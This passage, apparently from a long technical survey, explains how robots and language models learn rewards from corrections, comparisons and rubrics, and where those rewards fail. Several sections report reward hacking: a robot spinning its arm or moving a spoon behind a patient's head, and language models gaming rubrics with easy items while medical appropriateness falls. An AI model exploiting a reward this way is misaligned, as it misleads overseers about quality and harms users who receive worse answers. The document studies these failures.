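A person can correct a robot during a task by pushing its arm. The robot then has to infer the reason for the push. If its model lacks the criterion behind the push, the robot may attribute the push to a criterion the model does include, and so learn something false from a reasonable correction.

### Learning from a push

Roboticists call the measurable properties of a path its features, and these play the same role as objectives in the earlier examples. The robot gives each path a cost,

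$$C_\theta = \theta_1\Phi_1 + \theta_2\Phi_2 + \dots,$$

where each $\Phi$ is a feature added up along the path and each $\theta$ is its weight. The robot follows the path with the lowest cost. When someone pushes the arm, it estimates the path they wanted by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. It then updates the weights:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,(\Phi_{\text{bent}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}),$$

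where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the push reduced a feature, that feature's weight goes up, because the person apparently wants less of it.

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee, and its only feature is height above the table. The person pushes the arm down, which reduces the total height of the planned path from 6 to 5. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the weight on height rises by 0.2 and the next path is lower, as the person wanted.

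Now suppose the cup is tilting, and the person twists the robot's hand to level it. The robot has no feature for tilt. The twist happens to lift the arm slightly, so the total height goes from 6 to 6.5 and the weight on height falls by 0.1. The robot now carries the cup higher and still tilted, so the person has to push the arm back down to undo a change they didn't intend.

Robots can learn from pushes when they have the right features. In the user studies in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), people spent less time and effort on a robot that learned this way than on one that yielded to each push without learning. But pushes are imprecise and often change several features at once. To limit this problem, the robot can update only one feature's weight per push. In a task where only one weight needed correcting, this protected the correct weights but slowed learning of the wrong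 one. It cannot solve the tilt problem, because the robot would still choose a feature from its own list.

### Whether any weighting explains the push

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, had the robot estimate how well its features could explain what the person did. Their model assumes that people usually choose low-cost paths but sometimes choose worse ones:

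$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is a path and $\beta$ measures how closely the person's choices follow the cost function. If there were only two paths, with costs of 1 and 2, the person would choose the lower-cost path 95% of the time at $\beta = 3$ but about half the time at $\beta = 0.01$.

Most earlier methods fixed $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimated it together with the weights. If some weighting makes the person's behaviour look nearly optimal, the robot infers a high $\beta$ for that weighting. If none does, it infers a low $\beta$ for all of them, which suggests that something is missing from the model.

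For complete demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task, the robot used Bayes' rule to update the probability of every combination of 19 weightings and nine values of $\beta$. That would be too slow during a push, so the researchers used a shortcut. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push:

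$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Here, $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the smallest sufficient one, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push (seven for an arm with seven joints) and $\lambda$ is the weight on the person's effort. With $\lambda = 1$ and a push with a squared size of 10, $\hat\beta$ is 3.5 if the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, and 0.44 if it has a squared size of 2. The second value is lower because most of the person's effort went into something the features do not measure.

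The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that its features explain the push, using data from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then scales the update:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,p\,(\Phi_{\text{bent}} - \Phi_{\text{planned}}).$$

At $p = 0.1$, the twist that lowered the weight on height by 0.1 would lower it by only 0.01.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on demonstrations by asking 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the correct weighting with high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the robot had low confidence in every weighting.

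In a separate study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct either its height or the angle of the cup. The robot lacked the relevant feature in half the tasks, and in those, estimating $\beta$ brought its path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less. When the robot had the feature, estimating $\beta$ made no significant difference. Participants noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated $\beta$, but did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a misleading push stops the robot from getting worse but does not teach it to level the cup.

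The method can also fail to detect a missing feature. From a different starting position, some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also kept it well away from the laptop. The robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop, which is another case of omitted-variable bias. Bobu and colleagues warn that adding features can make this worse, because a large set of possible explanations will often include one that happens to fit.

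### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Neural networks can represent a very large set of explanations. Tien and colleagues, whose feeding robot spilled food it could not observe, also tested robots that had all the relevant information. As before, a network learned a reward from a program's comparisons, and a robot then trained on that reward. The team used 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch.

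| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing robot a higher score than the robot trained on the true reward. Training had therefore produced behaviour that scored well under the learned reward, so poor training did not cause the failures.

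In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast. In the training data, high-velocity examples had slightly higher true rewards, so the network gave velocity a small positive weight. This did little harm to its predictions on held-out examples, because they came from the same range of behaviour. The trained robot reached velocities far outside that range, where even a small weight produced a large reward. In the feeding task, nearly all the examples approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a lower signed distance. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

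Joint angles and velocities have no bearing on the true reward in the reaching task. Removing them from the network's inputs greatly improved the robot's behaviour, which got worse as the researchers left more of them in. A designer who gives a robot every available measurement to avoid missing something therefore risks making its behaviour worse with irrelevant ones. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the network was misusing a relevant one.

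Careless answers also sharply reduced the robots' performance, even though accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. Tien and colleagues found this by simulating people who answered somewhat randomly, made mistakes in 10% of comparisons, gave less weight to earlier events or skipped pairs in which both examples were bad. Some networks that predicted 99.5% of comparisons correctly led to worse behaviour than others that had less training data and predicted 98.5%.

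Tien and colleagues tried one way of penalising the robot for leaving the range of the training data, but the robot exploited the penalty as well and performed even worse. They suggest that other forms of the penalty might succeed. The approach resembles the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for departures from ordinary behaviour.

### Teaching the missing feature

More data and a larger network did not solve the scratching task. Adding one input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch greatly improved its performance, even though the network already had all the measurements needed to work this out. Teaching a robot a feature directly can therefore help even when the raw information is available.

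*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets people teach a robot a missing feature by moving its arm. If the robot's confidence in its explanation of a push is too low, it asks for feature traces. The person starts each trace where the feature is strong and moves the arm to where it is weak. To teach tilt, they could start with a cup on its side and gradually turn it upright.

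A neural network learns a value $\phi(s)$ between 0 and 1 for each state $s$ of the robot and its surroundings. For any two states in a trace, the earlier one should have more of the feature, so the network learns from comparisons using

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}},$$

where $s \succ s'$ means that $s$ has more of the feature. The network also learns that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. A trace of 39 states, the average in these experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces yield about 7,500 comparisons. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the original push, which it can now explain, to set the weight.

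In tests on a real robot arm, this method learned rewards closer to the true ones than those of a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Full demonstrations have to show both what matters and how much, and they provide little information about states that a good path avoids.

Twelve people then taught three features in simulation, with ten traces for each. Their features were less accurate on average than those the researchers taught, but the difference was not significant, and both were far better than random. Even with these features, the method learned better rewards than the other network learned from expert demonstrations on the real robot. But all the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach and supplied the pushes. The study therefore did not test whether people can identify what is missing when a robot's behaviour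 bothers them. Bobu and colleagues point out that a feature such as comfort might be too abstract to teach this way. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to teaching features one at a time before the robot learns to combine them.

A trace can itself be ambiguous. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) explain in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that dragging the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and changes its posture. They let people move the objects instead. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable, so a difference in motion cannot explain why it became acceptable.

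They tested this with a cup beside the laptop, where only the laptop mattered. None of their models learned the right feature from traces that moved the robot, because moving away from the cup also meant moving away from the laptop. When the traces moved the laptop instead, one model learned a feature close to the true one. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and the 2020 method could not connect the feature with the laptop. Moving objects can also express preferences that moving the arm cannot, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop. The researchers generated all the traces themselves, so it is unknown how well other people would produce them.

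### Features proposed by language models

Besides pushing the robot, a person can tell it what is wrong. The remark "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" identifies an object and a reason, which a push cannot do. Language models can turn such remarks into features, and can sometimes propose features without a remark.

*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called ALGAE. It shows a language model the person's demonstration and the best path under the robot's current reward, then prompts it to name a missing feature that would explain the difference and write code to measure it. The robot refits its reward weights with the new feature, and the process repeats until the two paths are close enough. In a simulated task of carrying coffee past a laptop, the resulting reward scored 0.90 on average when the goal moved,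 on a scale where 1 is the best possible path. However, the simulations measured closeness using the true features, which a real robot would not have, so a person would have to judge when the list of features was complete.

ALGAE can only add features, so it can accumulate ones that are irrelevant or too narrow. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which can also broaden and remove features. After the remark about the laptop, FLEX might add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to distance from all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The researchers tested FLEX on a simple navigation task, where 1 is again the best score.

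| Changes needed | FLEX | ALGAE | One request for a complete new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a feature | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Broaden a feature | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Add one and remove another | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Twelve people typed corrections to a simulated arm and rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers chose each participant's preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and these were easy for a language model to guess. According to the paper, FLEX fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. If someone wants the cup kept away from a particular notebook for sentimental reasons, generalising that to all paper would be a mistake. FLEX also treats every remark as information about which features matter, so it ignores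 requests for a larger weight, such as "stay even further away from the laptop".

### A missing feature or a careless person

A clumsy push looks much like one that concerns a missing feature, since both waste effort when measured by the robot's features. Learning less from the push is sensible either way, but the next step depends on the cause. Repeating the push will not help if a feature is missing, but asking the person to teach a new feature after a clumsy push wastes their time and may add a spurious one.

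Several demonstrations can help to distinguish human error from a missing feature, just as repeated questions can expose a hidden objective. In the cup experiment, two of the 12 people who were trying to avoid the laptop passed too close to it. The most likely value of $\beta$ was about 100 for one good demonstration and about 1 for all the demonstrations combined. Even so, the correct weighting still stood out in the combined data, whereas no weighting did when the feature was missing.

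This test fails if the missing feature correlates with one the robot has. It can also fail if the robot has the right feature but a wrong model of how people use it. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height at once, so sensible demonstrations looked careless. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

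Carelessness can also affect one feature and not the others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own level of attention, $\beta_i$:

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\theta_i\phi_i(x)\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a feature and $\theta_i$ is its weight in a reward, so higher values are better. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the choice of path, so someone who does not care about the laptop ($\theta_i = 0$) gives the same demonstrations as someone who cares but is not paying attention to it ($\beta_i = 0$). The robot cannot distinguish these two cases, however many such demonstrations it receives.

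The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. A language model first removes features that a typical person would not care about. The robot then names the uncertain feature, for example by saying that it does not know how to handle distance from the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Demonstrations after the robot named the feature raised the reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those after watching the robot perform the task lowered it by 0.016. The differences were significant but small. They also depended partly on how the robot learned, because it gave the named feature extra weight only when it had directed people's attention to it.

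In a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asked for comparisons instead. It kept what it had learned about well-taught features, discarded its estimates for the poorly taught ones and asked about those. In simulation, this improved the reward by an average of 13% after five questions, compared with a standard method that kept all the estimates. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature to consider improved the results further and made the questions easier. But in simulations with one poorly taught feature, the reward improved at first and then declined, because answers focused on that feature gave no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant in the study was unsure how much priority to give the feature they were told to consider.

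Both methods assume that the robot's list contains every relevant feature. Suppose the person is steering the arm around a cat, and the robot has no feature for cats. The arm's distance from the laptop will vary as the cat moves, and the robot may conclude that the person was careless about the laptop. Feature teaching instead assumes that the person knows what they want and the robot cannot represent it. A robot could try both explanations in turn. It could first ask about a feature it has and then, if the new demonstrations are still hard to explain, ask the person what else matters.

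In all these user studies, the researchers told participants what to want. This let them measure the robots' errors, but it removed the problem that Bond, Carlson and Keeney found with the business students, who could not list most of their own objectives. A person may push a robot's arm because something about its movement seems wrong, without yet knowing what. If the robot then asks which feature it lacks, they may name the first plausible one they think of, and the robot will learn that feature.

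## Language models trained on one score for several criteria

Developers of language models usually ask people which of two responses they prefer, but not why. A rater may choose a response because it is more accurate, more helpful, safer or better written. The training data record only the choice, and the model fitted to these choices combines all these reasons into one score for each response.

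### From comparisons to a reward

The fitted model, called a reward model, takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a score $r$. Researchers usually assume, as in the robot work above on learning features from traces, that the gap $r(a) - r(b)$ is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer response $a$ to response $b$. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters prefer $a$ to $b$ 73% of the time, the fitted gap is about 1.

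The developer then optimises the score in one of two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its responses get higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

BCEMOA's learned function could use only the objectives on its list. A reward model takes the whole text as input, so in principle it can learn any criterion that shows in the text, but it combines them all into one score. A curt, accurate response and a friendly one with a small mistake can get the same score, which gives the optimiser no basis for choosing between them. This does no harm if every rater trades off accuracy and friendliness in the same way, because one number can represent one set of trade-offs. It becomes a problem when the trade-offs vary between answers and nobody records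 how.

### When raters have different criteria in mind

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the learned model, such as the criterion a rater had in mind, the rater's identity or a passing mistake.

Suppose raters judge 60% of comparisons by a criterion that gives response A a utility of 1 and response B a utility of 0. They judge the other 40% by a criterion that gives A a utility of 0 and B a utility of 10. Raters then prefer A in 60% of comparisons, and the fitted model scores A higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$, even though the average utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

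A comparison records only which option won, so the data don't include B's ten-point advantage. If B scored 1 on the second criterion instead of 10, the answers would be the same, but A would have the higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data.

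They also prove what standard fitting does recover. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of answers that prefer $a$ to $b$, with a half for comparing an option with itself. The Borda count of an option, named after an 18th-century voting rule, is its average share of wins over all $N$ options:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_b p(a,b).$$

The theorem is that the fitted model scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$. It assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. It holds because the best fit reproduces each option's total share of wins, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance of winning against each opponent, so its total must also be larger.

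The Borda count follows the majority when there are two options, but with more it depends on which other options raters saw. Suppose a third response, C, is worse than B on both criteria.

| Response | First criterion (60% of answers) | Second criterion (40%) | Average utility | Borda count, A and B only | Borda count, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
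| C | −1 | 5 | 1.4 | – | 0.30 |

Adding C puts B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B also has the highest average utility, but this is a coincidence. If each criterion belongs to a different group of people, those who favour A can restore its lead by falsely ranking C above B, which cuts B's count to 0.43. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport in this way.

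The fitted model ranks options by average utility if the hidden context acts like ordinary noise, with an effect that varies independently and by similar amounts for every option. The example does not meet this condition, because the effect varies far more for B than for A.

Average utility requires a common scale for the two criteria, so it is not always the better standard. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. This protects against a small group with extreme preferences, a danger Siththaranjan and colleagues also mention, but it works badly when the minority has far more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users find information about grants for poorer students slightly annoying. Training would teach the chatbot to leave that information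 out. The same problem arises with safety, because a dangerous response can lose the same number of comparisons as a mildly irritating one.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged about half of its response pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, without labelling which criterion applied to each pair in the combined data. They then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful.

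| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness comparisons predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, scored cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full distribution, scored by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
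| Full distribution, scored cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last four rows show their remedy, learning a distribution of scores for each response. One version learns a mean and a standard deviation, and the other learns the probability of each of several fixed scores. The distribution is wide where raters using different criteria disagree, and it stays wide however much data the model gets. The text of the responses explained 77% to 89% of the variation in utility when the first version learned from one criterion, but only 53% when it learned from both. A developer could therefore detect the hidden criterion even without a record of it.

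The cautious rule scores each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Suppose the distributions are normal, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for a harmful response, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for a refusal. The cautious scores are then about −1.5 and 0.3, so the refusal ranks higher. All of the improvement came from this rule, since the new models did worse than the standard one when responses were scored by their means. The rule does not account for why raters disagree, so it would mark down a harmless joke that divides them just as it marks down a dangerous recipe. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the scores but did not train a chatbot on them.

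Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on the same dataset. The mixed models got 57% of items right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks, counting only test items that at least one single-criterion model got right. The loss from mixing is smaller than these figures suggest. The two single-criterion models often disagree, so at least one of them is right on most items, and guessing between two responses would score about 50%.

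On four tests with responses that look helpful but do not follow the instructions, the harmlessness models were right 64% to 74% of the time. The mixed models were right only 21% to 43% of the time, almost the same as the helpfulness models. On these tests, the mixed models therefore followed the helpfulness criterion rather than balancing the two, even though the harmlessness models were more accurate.

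### Length as an accidental criterion

Raters can also reward something outside the intended criteria. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that most of the reward gains from training for helpfulness came from longer responses. Training with a reward for length alone produced most of the same improvement.

Omitted-variable bias also occurs when a reward model detects length more easily than completeness. Longer responses tend to be more complete, so the model attributes some of the value of completeness to length. Training a language model on this reward can then raise the score by adding words without adding content.

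Language models now often do the judging, and they still tend to rank longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how the same judge ranked different answers to the same medical question, allowing for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared. Answers twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher for one set of questions, and up to 3 places higher for longer conversations. However, the longer answers may also have contained more useful information.

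*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) separates the two explanations better. All six judges graded against written criteria, and all scored longer answers to the same question higher. But writers whose answers averaged about 520 characters scored 0.868, while those averaging about 230 scored 0.875. This suggests that the judges rewarded coverage of the criteria, and that length was only correlated with coverage.

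Removing length from the reward is difficult. Some of the best recent reward models overcorrect and penalise longer responses, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a length penalty. Its responses became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

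Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can give identical results whether a fix for a bias has worked, moved the bias elsewhere or gone too far, even if the testers know the true reward of every response. Testers can distinguish these outcomes by testing responses from the newly trained model and tracking several features besides length. None of the 30 published fixes that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

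### Optimising the score too far

Even a reward model that omits no criterion makes errors, and optimising its score selects for them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements of this effect. Human judgments were too expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimised the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model.

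The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence $K$, which expresses how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the gain in gold score was close to

$$d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n, \qquad d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for illustration, the gain peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. Choosing from a larger number would give a worse result.

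Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. A penalty on divergence only stopped the optimisation earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues point out that random errors cannot explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising under optimisation, though by less than the proxy predicted. The errors must therefore get worse in the responses that optimisation favours. An omitted criterion would have this effect, but it was not the cause here, since both models received the same text and the labels reflected everything that affected the gold score.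 Any criterion that human raters overlook adds to the problem.

The newest measurements concern how much more data can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, learned models of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

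$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In their experiments, the peak gold score followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely, even after they made the labels noisy enough to change a third of them. For the smallest model, $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, but either curve flattens quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%.

The formula also suggests a stopping rule, in which a developer lets $K$ grow only about as fast as $\ln M$. All of this assumes that the comparisons reflect true utility, with no criterion left out.

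### Separate scores and written criteria

An obvious response to mixing is to score each criterion separately. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains why this gives more information. In an overall comparison, a criterion with a weight of 0.2 contributes a fifth of its difference to the result. Because information about that difference scales with the square of the weight, an overall verdict gives only a twenty-fifth as much information about the criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone, if the comparisons are otherwise equally close. With five such criteria, judging each one separately takes five verdicts instead of one but gives 25 times as much information about each.

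Keeping the scores separate during training may also help. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared a model that had a separate output layer for each of three criteria with one trained on the equally weighted sum of the three scores.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
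| Trained on the sum | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| Separate output layers | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

The model trained on the sum was more helpful but did worse on the other two criteria. However, the two models also used different training algorithms, so the sum may not be the only cause.

Many developers now write the criteria down in a rubric, which lists what a good response to a particular prompt should contain. A language model checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the response satisfies. Anyone can read the list and see which items a response failed.

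But the reward is still a weighted sum, which mixes the criteria back into one number. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how this affects medical advice. If a rubric gives equal weight to sending a patient to hospital and to a reminder to drink water, a model can make up for missing the first by adding the second, which is much easier. The researchers edited answers to test how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

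They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on such rubrics. They measured coverage with the usual kind of rubric and appropriateness with physicians' criteria that they had kept out of training. A language model scored both.

| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

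In the last row, the model earns the reward for a group of criteria only if its response meets all of them, so meeting an easy criterion is worth little unless the response also meets the hard ones in its group. Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. Mixing the criteria therefore caused part of the decline, but most of the loss remained after grouping.

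Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) looks at judges that give each criterion a graded score. Suppose meeting one criterion moves the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and meeting another moves it from 0.4 to 0.6. The judge is right about both, but the first counts four times as much.

However, *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that different ways of weighting and combining the criteria made little consistent difference to how well rubrics evaluated responses. The two findings are compatible because that study ranked existing responses, whereas training produces new ones that exploit the scoring formula. Similarly, a search can exploit a preference model more than a choice from a fixed list can.

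### Training hard on an incomplete rubric

Writing a rubric requires people to list their objectives, which they do badly. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted rubric items into five broad aspects of chat quality, including factual reliability and communication style, and found that the rubric for a single prompt covers only some of the aspects that matter.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that favours rubrics, cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria fails to capture some possible true reward. The survey uses this proof to argue against single scores, but the proof applies equally to rubrics. It doesn't show how often the failure occurs, and neither does the narrow spike that Cross and colleagues constructed.

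A model trained on a rubric can fail because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes by checking the judge's decisions against three stronger models. With a weak judge on medical questions, the share of newly credited rubric items that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with a strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

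The strong judge did not solve the second problem. When the three stronger models compared responses using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, the same three preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had changed their ratings as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
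| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. Mahmoud and colleagues have not shown that this imbalance caused the decline, but the pattern is what one would expect from the theorem on incomplete proxies.

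The damage grows with training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded an 8-billion-parameter model every 20 steps on medical prompts from outside its training set. The score from the judge used in training kept rising and reached 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Both judges used the same rubric, so the gap between their scores mainly reflects the weaker judge's errors and does not include the harm from missing criteria.

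Yang and colleagues' remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's items at every step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. On science questions, dropping half the items raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4, but the score still fell by 16 points from its peak. Dropping items also cannot make up for a criterion missing from the rubric.

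The models trained in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and most were much smaller. The experiments establish how the failure happens, but it could be much larger or smaller in the strongest current models.

### The case for a single score

Listing criteria prevents mixing only if the developer also changes how the reward combines them, and it makes omission more likely. An overall preference mixes the criteria but is less likely to omit one. A rater who finds an answer rambling can reject it without having thought of conciseness as a criterion, and a reward model can learn from that rejection.

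Xia and colleagues similarly argue that overall preferences reflect a fairly complete set of human standards. Even with a rubric, one overall judgment can be better than a sum of scores for each criterion. In the medical study, asking the judge to score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than grouping the criteria did.

A single score can also represent trade-offs that a sum with fixed weights cannot. For example, harmlessness matters much more when someone asks how to make a poison than when they ask for a pasta recipe. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to change the weights, provided the raters' criterion can be inferred from the prompt. A chatbot has to give one answer, so somebody must decide how to trade the criteria off even when they are scored separately. Separate scores do let a developer inspect that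 decision and change it later without collecting new comparisons.

Xia and colleagues got their best chat results by giving each aspect in the rubric equal influence, then adding the part of the overall preference score that the rubric could not predict. This part is the remainder $e$ from the hand-worked regression, where $f_2$ was the missing objective. It can contain criteria that the rubric's writers forgot, but it also contains any accidental preference that the rubric does not explain, such as a liking for longer answers. Someone still has to read the responses that score highly on it and decide which of the two it reflects.
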